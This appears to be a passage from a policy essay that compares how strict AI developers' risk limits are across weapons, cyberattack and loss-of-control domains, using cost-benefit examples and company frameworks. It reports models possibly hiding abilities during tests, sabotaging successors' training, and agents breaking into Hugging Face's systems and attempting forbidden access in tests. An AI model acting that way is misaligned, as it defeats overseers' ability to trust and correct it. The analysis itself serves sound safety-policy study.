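However, the ordinary cost-benefit test still works when the projects are few and small, and the AI safeguards in the worked example together cost only $590 million a year, less than a thousandth of 1% of a world economy worth over $100 trillion. The theory would matter if the only effective safeguard were to give up a large share of the wealth AI could create, or if society had many catastrophes to prevent. Suppose there were many independent catastrophes, and preventing each one was worth 2% of consumption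 and cost 1.5%. Society should then prevent only 17 of them if η is 2, and 6 if η is 4.

The theory therefore gives a government a possible reason to leave one catastrophe uncontrolled. It gives an individual developer very little excuse to do so, because the developer's safeguards won't use up the money society needs to prevent pandemics. The main model also treats a catastrophe as a fall in consumption, which poorly describes one that kills everyone.

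### How hard are AI risks to reduce?

Stelling and colleagues sort AI safeguards into three kinds. Containment stops people from stealing a model and the model from copying itself elsewhere. Deployment measures, such as filters and monitoring, prevent misuse. Assurance processes provide evidence that a system is safe when the first two are not enough.

A filter against weapons requests checks what users ask and what the model answers. Its main drawback is false refusals, such as blocking a student or a vaccine researcher. Suppose 1 request in a million comes from someone trying to make a weapon, and a filter blocks 95% of those requests and 0.1% of harmless ones. It then refuses about 1,050 harmless requests for each dangerous one it stops. If each false refusal costs the user $2 in lost time, stopping one dangerous request costs about $2,100. At $5 million a life, preventing an attack that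 kills 1 million people is worth $5 trillion. The filter is worthwhile if each dangerous request it blocks has at least a 1 in 2.4 billion chance of preventing such an attack.

Filters are a worse fit for cyberattacks, because a request to find a flaw in a program may look the same whether the user wants to fix it or exploit it. Developers can instead restrict the most capable cyber tools to vetted customers. By Anterola and colleagues' rough estimates, this would prevent about $68 billion of harm a year. Vetting is therefore worthwhile as long as the excluded users lose no more than that in benefits, or no more than $680 billion under a gross disproportion factor of 10. Both figures would fall by about three-quarters if defensive AI cancelled the harm from less skilled attackers.

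Monitoring and security protect several domains at once, which makes it harder to claim that any one domain is especially expensive. Suppose a $240 million monitoring programme prevents 20 expected deaths in each of the three domains, and a developer will spend up to $5 million per death prevented. A developer that assigns the whole cost to loss of control would calculate $12 million per death and reject the programme. Counting the deaths prevented in all three domains lowers the figure to $4 million, and the developer would accept it. Martin and Pindyck make a similar allowance for policies against nuclear terrorism that also help prevent bioterrorism.

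Security against states is harder than security against criminals, because a state can spend far more and can recruit or threaten employees. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters or monitoring, so weak security limits what the other safeguards can achieve. If the chance of theft by a state accounts for 8 expected deaths a year, even perfect filters can't bring the total below 8. The developer has to count that risk even though someone else would commit the crime. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, expects operators to assess foreseeable risks from outside their sites when they can act to reduce them.

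Developers don't know what works against loss of control. Stelling and colleagues found that safeguards against it were "vastly underdeveloped" in the twelve companies' published policies, which mostly described research directions. They write that a developer can argue a system is safe because it is unable to do serious harm, because safeguards would hold even if it tried, or because it is unlikely to try. The first argument weakens as models improve. The third depends on evidence about a model's aims, and a capable model might conceal its abilities or work around restrictions, which makes test results harder to trust.

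So nobody can reliably estimate what reducing this risk would cost, which doesn't mean the cost is high. A company can't show that a measure is grossly disproportionate without estimating its costs and benefits, and there may be cheap measures that nobody has tried. Where there is no established good practice, as with a new technology, HSE expects companies to ask what more they could do and to compare the risk, from first principles, with the sacrifice needed to reduce it.

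Experts don't seem to think loss of control is much harder to reduce than other AI risks. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, pragmatic measures cut the estimated chance of the worst level of harm by 43% for weapons and cyberattacks and by 47% for misalignment. These figures are rough, but they don't support a much looser limit for loss of control.

### Ought implies can

Philosophers often hold that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. A developer could therefore argue that no one may require it to cut the risk of losing control to 10 expected deaths a year, because no one knows how.

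A limit on risk only sets a condition for going ahead, so a developer that can't reduce a risk enough can still comply by not building or releasing the model. Similarly, a driver who can't drive safely at any speed in thick fog can stop the car. Stelling and colleagues accordingly recommend that companies commit to pausing development or deployment if they can't put the required controls in place.

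The developer might reply that stopping would defeat its purpose. HSE makes some allowance for this. If a business can't achieve its essential purpose without a particular design, inspectors can't use the "reasonably practicable" test to forbid that design, and can only ask how to reduce its risks. But HSE expects such cases to be rare, and the allowance covers only how far a company must reduce a risk, not whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

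A company's inability to reduce a risk can also be its own fault. Someone who spends the rent money on a holiday still owes the rent. Similarly, a developer that spends heavily on making models more capable and little on controlling them may be unable to make its next model safe, but this isn't a good reason to give it a looser limit. If it were, companies could loosen their limits by neglecting safety research.

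The difficulty of reducing a risk is a stronger excuse when stopping is no longer possible or would make things worse. A developer that has published a model's weights can't recall the copies, so its duty can only cover what it can still do, such as helping others build defences. Similarly, dismantling an old nuclear plant may raise the risk for a while, and the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects operators to compare that increase with the risk of doing nothing. Difficulty can justify tolerating such a risk for a time, but not creating another one like it.

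### If rivals continue

A developer may be able to stop but argue that this would achieve little, because a competitor would release a similar model anyway. Koessler and colleagues discuss whether risk estimates should account for the systems competitors are likely to release. They warn that if estimates did this, each company might behave recklessly, partly because it expects the others to.

Suppose two companies are each allowed to add 10 expected deaths a year. Each has a model that would add 100 if it were the only one available, but a second model would add no more. Each company thinks the other is 90% likely to release, so it calculates that its own release would add 10% of 100, or 10 expected deaths, which is exactly its limit. Both release their models, adding 100 expected deaths a year, although neither company has exceeded its limit. Stelling and colleagues note that several companies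 already measure risk relative to competitors, and that this could weaken standards across the industry.

Even when rivals will continue, the argument is also weaker than it looks. If the competitor is six months behind, waiting still prevents 50 expected deaths. A second model might also be easier to misuse than the first, or reach different people.

Rivals posing the same risk may justify a looser limit on misuse, but it is a weak reason to loosen the limit on loss of control. If a rival's unfiltered model already gives people the same help with a pathogen, a second model may add little risk. But one company's system escaping doesn't prevent another's from escaping. If each of two systems has an independent 1 in a billion yearly chance of causing a permanent loss of control, running both roughly doubles the risk.

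A more careful version of the argument is that a responsible company should stay in the market to displace a worse one. For example, its model might cause 100 expected deaths and a rival's 150. If every customer would otherwise choose the rival, releasing the model prevents 50 expected deaths, but if customers use both, the release may add 100. The company needs evidence that its model would replace the rival's, and it has a commercial motive to assume so.

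A regulator can largely avoid the problem by binding all the companies in its jurisdiction. HSE ignores the size and finances of individual companies to keep a level playing field, and it warns that a practice can be inadequate even if the whole industry follows it. Foreign rivals remain a difficulty, but ONR says it lacks the authority to weigh national considerations such as defence or "keeping the lights on". A government that answers to voters is better placed than a safety regulator or a developer to accept more risk for the sake of national competition.

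### Difficulty under the five tests

Tractability probably passes the first test because the cost of safeguards likely differs between domains, although the evidence for loss of control is too thin to show by how much. It passes the second test because expected harm doesn't include the cost of reducing that harm.

On the third test, difficulty supports a looser limit on residual risk. How much looser depends on the price per life, the disproportion factor and the ceiling. In the worked example, the strictness ratio for the harder domain was 0.1 with one price per life and 0.2 with a disproportion factor of 10. If the ceiling equals the equal-harm allowance, the ratio can't fall below 1. Developers should also start work on safeguards earlier when a risk is harder to reduce.

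Under the fourth test, a developer that asks for looser limits where safeguards are expensive must also do more than the equal-harm rule requires where they are cheap. It must use the same price per life in both cases and count the benefits of shared safeguards in every domain they protect. A developer that justifies its own release by pointing to a rival's likely release must also accept that rivals may use its release to justify theirs.

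The British test dates from 1949 and was not designed for AI, but the estimates of what safeguards would cost come largely from the companies that would pay for them. A regulator can guard against this conflict of interest by fixing the price, the disproportion factor and the ceiling before a developer tests its model, and by having someone else check the estimates.

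## Do the differences between developers' limits match these reasons?

Developers have already chosen how strict to make their limits, whether or not they considered equal strictness. The table below shows whether each reason, as its supporters state it, would make a limit stricter or looser than the equal-harm rule.

| Reason | Chemical and biological weapons | Cyberattack | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
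| Irreversibility | Neither | Neither | Stricter |
| Many deaths at once | Stricter | Neither | Stricter |
| No upper bound on harm | Stricter for pathogens that could kill everyone | Neither | Stricter |
| Unknown probabilities | Stricter | Neither | Stricter |
| Public dread | Stricter | Neither | Stricter |
| Difficulty of reducing the risk | Stricter, since filters are cheap | Looser, since filters fit badly | Unclear, since nobody knows the cost |

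Much of the extra strictness disappears once a careful estimate of expected harm includes the deaths and the uncertainty. Even so, a developer who followed these reasons would be at least as strict on loss of control as on weapons, and loosest on cyberattack. Some published policies are loosest on cyberattack, but they make firmer promises about weapons than about loss of control, which the table gives no reason to expect.

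### What the companies have promised

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, which took effect in July 2026, lists four capability thresholds. For each one, Anthropic separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks every developer should be able to show.

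| Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do itself | What every developer should show |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its current filters, access controls and security, or better ones | Individuals and small teams do not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| AI replaces the scarce experts needed to design new weapons | Extend the same protections to more uses, and advise policymakers | The same for well-funded groups, with much stronger security |
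| Misaligned AI has enough access and skill for serious sabotage | Report its models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | AI systems will not commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a global catastrophe |
| AI automates the work of top research teams | Pursue ambitious security research, log critical development work, test alignment and publish reports with outside review | Protection against states, malicious insiders and the AI systems themselves |

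Anthropic expects to meet the recommendations for known weapons and for misaligned AI, but it doesn't guarantee that it will meet either. It doesn't say that it expects to meet the recommendation for new weapons. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi takes this kind of silence to mean that Anthropic probably doesn't expect to.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy implied that the company would stop if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. Anthropic now promises to delay only in a few cases, such as when it has a very capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It argues that stopping alone would let less careful rivals set the pace.

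OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI's leaders decide on the advice of an internal safety group, and a board committee oversees them.

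In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise this framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company needed a broader approach for more capable models. By November, the company had introduced safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

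Within months of Anthropic's framework, Google DeepMind adopted a broadly similar one, and thezvi notes that cyber ability is one of Google's core tests. In 2025, xAI, which makes the Grok models, reportedly took a different approach by setting maximum failure rates on tests.

### Anthropic's missing cyber limit

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sets thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automated AI research, but only lists cyber operations as an ability to watch. Anthropic was unsure where to set a cyber threshold and thought stronger safeguards might prove unnecessary, for example because defenders could use the same abilities. For the weapons, it saw "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities".

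This contrast is partly right, since a software company can send a patch to all its customers in a day, while a new vaccine takes months to test and distribute. But good defence lowers the harm that attacks do, so it belongs in the estimate of expected harm. If defenders prevented half of the harm that a model would otherwise add, the equal-harm rule would already allow a more capable model. Good defence is therefore a reason to set a higher capability threshold, but not to go without one. The cyber estimate by Anterola and colleagues stayed far above their benchmark even when it accounted for strong defensive AI.

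In February 2026, version 3.0 removed cyber operations and radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite as a whole: tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone. None of these reasons is specific to cyberattacks. Anthropic's example of an ambiguous threshold was in biology, where it kept the limit and applied the safeguards as a precaution.

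Williams and Freund also found no explanation for the change. They suggest that Anthropic may now think these risks are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm, and point out that cyber was never a formal category with its own threshold. thezvi raises the less charitable suspicion that Anthropic may have dropped the category because its models would pass every test.

The July 2026 policy offers some support for the charitable reading. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" there to mean the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, and few cyberattacks would do that much damage. But if Anthropic dropped the category for this reason, it counted the low death toll twice, because the equal-harm rule already allows less deadly events a higher probability. The rule still caps that probability, whereas dropping the category removes the cap.

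According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), companies and other partners used Anthropic's Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems between April and July 2026. This suggests that the models were highly skilled at finding flaws soon after Anthropic rewrote its policy in February. However, finding flaws is only part of a destructive attack, and these later results can't show what Anthropic knew when it rewrote the policy.

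In practice, Anthropic restricts cyber use heavily. It offers approved security professionals three tiers of access. The least restricted tier is for organisations that test systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews these organisations together with the US government. To test the safeguards, Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 try ten simulated attack challenges five times each. With ordinary access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. The model completed 4 of 50 attempts in the tier for defenders and 34 of 50 in the tier for authorised penetration testers.

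So Anthropic still seems to worry about cyberattacks, judging by how it treats ordinary users. The difference is in how firmly it has committed itself. A change to the Responsible Scaling Policy needs approval from Anthropic's board and an entry in a public log. Because the policy has no cyber threshold, Anthropic could weaken its cyber safeguards without changing the policy.

Anthropic deals with legal definitions of catastrophe in separate compliance documents, so it may have written cyber rules elsewhere. An outsider can't learn from the policy's text or change log why Anthropic removed the category or how much cyber harm it accepts. As it stands, the omission fails the third test because no reason for it comes with an estimate of its size. It also fails the fourth, because Anthropic responded to ambiguous evidence in biology by keeping a limit.

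### Different arguments for weapons and for sabotage

Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for safety on both weapons and misaligned AI, but they should argue for different things. For known weapons, they should argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. For misaligned AI, they should argue that their systems won't commit sabotage that leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe".

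Both standards limit an increase in probability, so how much harm they allow depends on the starting probability. Suppose that "significantly" and "substantially" both mean a 10% increase. In the first biological example, attackers without AI caused 2 expected deaths a year, so a 10% increase adds 0.2. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone is 1 in 100,000 without sabotage, a 10% increase adds 8,000 expected deaths a year, and the sabotage standard is 40,000 times looser than the biological one. If that chance is 1 in 8 billion, the increase adds 0.1 expected deaths a year, and the sabotage standard is twice as strict as the biological one. Anthropic gives no starting probability for either domain.

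The word "irreversibly" also narrows the recommendation. Anthropic explains that irreversible sabotage would generally mean sabotage that nobody notices. For example, a model might alter how its successors are trained, or the evidence people use to judge whether they are safe. This fits the best version of the argument from irreversibility, that loss of control can destroy people's ability to correct mistakes. But that argument supports giving irreversible sabotage extra weight, while the recommendation leaves reversible sabotage out. thezvi calls irreversibility a high bar for sabotage to count.

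Anthropic's practice seems to go further than its recommendation. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* makes separate arguments, for reversible and irreversible threats, that safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm. It also claims that severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive is very unlikely, and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to mitigate the harm if such misalignment exists.

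Phrases like these are hard to convert into a limit. Suppose "very unlikely" means that pervasive misalignment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in a year, and "somewhat likely" means that safeguards have a 60% chance of containing it. The yearly chance of uncontained pervasive misalignment would then be 1 in 2,500. Even if only 1 in 100,000 such failures killed everyone, the yearly chance of extinction would be 1 in 250 million, about three times the equal-harm limit of 1 in 800 million. Slightly different readings of the phrases would put the risk well within the limit.

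The required evidence differs too. For weapons, Anthropic wants a strong case that people cannot reliably get around a developer's restrictions. For sabotage, it says the argument may at first be fairly simple and rest mainly on what the models cannot do, as long as the risk is "merely plausible". That seems reasonable for a weak model, but a model capable of sabotage may also be able to hide its abilities during tests, so the standard of proof should rise quickly with capability. Anthropic accepts this for its highest threshold, where it asks for very high standards of evidence because AI systems may have manipulated the evidence.

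Anthropic's fourth threshold covers any field where fast progress could threaten international security, including energy, robotics and weapons development. For now Anthropic evaluates only AI research, partly because it considers this field "more tractable to assess" than the others. It also says this focus probably suits current models, and that faster AI research alone could make all the other threats develop very quickly.

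A risk that is easy to assess isn't necessarily easy to reduce. A developer with limited time can reasonably begin with the field where tests work best, but that is no basis for deciding how much harm to allow in the others. A field with no test has no working limit, however dangerous it is. The second reason is better because it concerns the size of the risk. It would justify starting with AI research even if another field were easier to measure.

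Anthropic's measure has also changed several times. A model would pass the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubled and AI was plausibly a large part of the cause. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one, so if a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective computing power, a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

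In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that a constant overall pace of progress doesn't cross its threshold, even if progress would be much slower without AI. For example, if an index of AI ability rises by a steady 16 points a year but would rise by only 4 without AI tools, the threshold isn't crossed even though AI has quadrupled the pace. Anthropic explains that such a trend may just continue, while the threshold is meant to catch progress that speeds itself up. That reason is coherent, but a company whose researchers depend that heavily on AI is also more exposed to sabotage.

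The removal of a lower threshold deserves more scrutiny. Version 2.2 of the policy had a threshold for AI that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a much higher one.

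The fifth test is meant to guard against this kind of sequence. Anthropic had argued that the old policy rewarded companies for not declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because the consequences were so burdensome. Williams and Freund report this argument and largely accept the reasons for the rewrite, although they worry about the loss of the promise to pause. In Anthropic's defence, it had already promised a report on sabotage risk for every model clearly beyond Claude Opus 4.5, and version 3.0 added sabotage as a separate category. The company may have replaced a vague trigger with more useful regular reporting.

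We can't tell from the record whether Anthropic would have made the same change if Claude Opus 4.6 had been far below the old threshold. thezvi wanted another threshold between what that model could do and the start of runaway progress. Anthropic concedes in its current policy that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds "may be sensible", but it has not added one.

A second problem is that Anthropic mostly judges its own arguments. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk report is adequate. Outside review is required only if the report covers a model past the research threshold and its public version leaves out important information, or if the trust that helps govern the company asks for it. thezvi objects that a company can always write a safety case that convinces itself if it wants to badly enough.

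### A Critical model with restricted access

OpenAI has a written cyber threshold and has applied it. The company announced in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra built a chain of exploits that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer running it.

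OpenAI decided to release the model anyway, with its most advanced cyber abilities available at first only to a small group of testers and later to more defenders. It said that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". As evidence, it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated High, refused 59%.

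The share of requests that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, nearly fivefold. But Astra is also better at hacking. If each of its answers does six times as much damage as one from the older model, the harm from answered requests rises by about a quarter despite the better refusals. Besides refusals, OpenAI uses automated filters and watches accounts for abuse. It has not published an estimate of the harm that remains after all these safeguards, and without one nobody can compute a strictness ratio.

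OpenAI's main reason for giving anyone these abilities is that defenders need them to find and fix flaws. Defenders can find flaws with the same skills that attackers use, whereas knowing how to make nerve gas helps defenders less. But the attacks that defenders prevent should already lower the estimated harm from the release, so the argument supports a looser limit only if the benefits go beyond preventing attacks. OpenAI hasn't said how large it thinks those benefits are. It also has a commercial motive, since Fortune (2026) reported that it sees sales of defensive cyber tools as a critical revenue stream.

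The critics mainly object to the standard, "sufficiently minimize." A critic in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found it very unclear what level of assurance would be enough for safeguards against misuse or against misaligned models. The phrase could mean 10 expected deaths a year or 10,000, and it could mean different things in different domains. If OpenAI had a model at the Critical level in biology that refused 91.5% of dangerous requests, outsiders couldn't tell from the framework whether OpenAI would release the model.

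OpenAI does fairly well on timing. It wrote the Critical definition before it had a model that met it, and it applied the definition even though this meant pausing one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and holding back its largest planned run for longer. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. In November, it said it was holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

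OpenAI announced the revision of its framework on 18 August, eleven days after it concluded that Astra might be at the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked the rewrite to that finding and to a July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The changes OpenAI described at the time added requirements. Whether the revised limits will be stricter overall depends on the new framework, which has to define "sufficiently" better than the old one did.

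Who applies OpenAI's limits is also disputed. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, and OpenAI replied that the team still existed. If the report is right, OpenAI's limits depend more on the judgment of people who also have products to release.

OpenAI's cyber level also makes domains harder to compare, because it covers two routes to harm. A criminal might use Astra to attack a hospital, or Astra might attack the hospital without anyone asking it to. The second is a loss of control as well as a cyberattack. Suppose a developer allows 10 expected deaths a year in each domain, and estimates 8 from criminals using its models and 6 from unauthorised attacks by the models themselves. It is over the cyber limit if it counts all 14 as cyber risk, but within both limits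 if it counts the 6 as loss of control.

The Hugging Face incident was of this mixed kind, since agents taking a cyber test compromised an outside company's systems. In tests based on it, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to get into forbidden systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI treats this as evidence of better alignment. The result is encouraging about one kind of misbehaviour, but OpenAI designed the test, and the result can't be used to estimate the probability of a lasting loss of control.

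### One in 20 and one in two

The limits that xAI reportedly set in 2025 look easier to compare because they are numbers. The company would deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology questions and gave dishonest answers less than half the time on a test that xAI used as its measure of loss of control. The company may have revised these figures since.

A critic could say that xAI allows a failure rate ten times as high for loss of control as for biological weapons, the opposite of what most of the reasons in the table support. A model that lies in nearly half of its test answers hardly seems under control. xAI could reply that the test pressures models to lie, and that a false answer there is far less dangerous than instructions for growing a pathogen.

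The percentages measure different kinds of failure, so comparing them can't settle this argument. Ranking them requires estimating how much harm each failure leads to. Suppose that people who want to make a pathogen send a model 1,000 restricted questions a year, and that each answer adds a 1 in 10 million chance of an attack that kills 1 million people. If the model answers 1 in 20 of the questions, it answers 50 a year, which adds 5 expected deaths a year.

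Suppose that a model that always lied would have a 1 in a billion yearly chance of causing a permanent loss of control that kills everyone, and that the chance falls in proportion to how often it lies. At a rate of 1 in 2, the limit allows 4 expected deaths a year, so it is slightly stricter than the limit on biology. If that model's chance is 1 in a million instead, the limit allows 4,000 and is 800 times looser than the limit on biology. We can't tell from the percentages alone which chance is closer to the truth.

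The other companies' limits have the same problem, though their wording makes it less obvious. Comparing the strictness of "significantly more likely", a doubling of the pace of AI progress and a 91.5% refusal rate requires a risk model that converts each into expected harm. Outsiders can at least check whether xAI has complied with its reported limits, which is harder with a "strong argument". But a developer that chooses the test also influences how demanding a given percentage is, so a rate that sounds cautious may be easy to meet.

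Applying the five tests also requires a stated reason for the difference between 1 in 20 and 1 in 2, because the reason can't be inferred from the numbers alone. An outsider would need to know why xAI chose dishonesty as its measure, and whether it had seen its models' scores before it settled on 1 in 2.

### One definition of catastrophe

Some legislators have tried to treat the domains alike. California's SB 53 applies its definition of a catastrophe (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage) to every domain, and New York's RAISE Act reportedly uses the same figures. Under such a definition, a cyberattack can't be excluded for being the wrong kind of harm.

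But a definition of catastrophe sets no maximum probability. Suppose a developer allows a yearly chance of 20% for a cyberattack that kills 60 people and 1 in a million for a pandemic that kills 1 million. Both events meet the definition, yet the developer accepts 12 expected deaths a year from the first and one from the second. California's law requires developers to publish how they assess and manage such risks, but this would reveal the difference only if they published the probabilities.

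The EU takes a similar approach through its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which spells out duties under the AI Act. The code has each developer set its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. This makes sense when regulators know less than companies about new systems. It also means that a developer can choose unequal criteria for different risks, and the regulator has to judge the reasons one company at a time.

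Companies have responded by keeping two sets of documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit California's SB 53 and the EU code, but said that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic does much the same. A $2 billion cyberattack would count as a catastrophe under SB 53, but probably not under the plain meaning that Anthropic uses in its own policy.

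A company may have good reasons to define catastrophic risk differently from the law. It may want to go beyond what the law requires, and a definition that includes smaller catastrophes could distract it from risks that threaten everyone. But if its strongest safeguards depend on its own definition, a risk that only the legal definition covers may get weaker protection without anyone having argued that it should. A company could prevent this by listing each domain's thresholds under both definitions and explaining the differences.

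OpenAI's leaders have since suggested limits that don't depend on domains. InfoCom's Greek-language report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) says that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The main measure would be perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. The requirements at the first limit would focus on whether people can monitor the model's behaviour.

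The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A general limit would also affect the domains unequally. Two models with the same score could differ greatly in what they know about pathogens, depending on their training data. Even for one model, cyber and biological risk could reach 10 expected deaths a year at different scores. If regulators chose a single limit strict enough for the more dangerous domain, it would be stricter than the equal-harm rule requires in the other, and they would still need a risk model for each domain to find out by how much.
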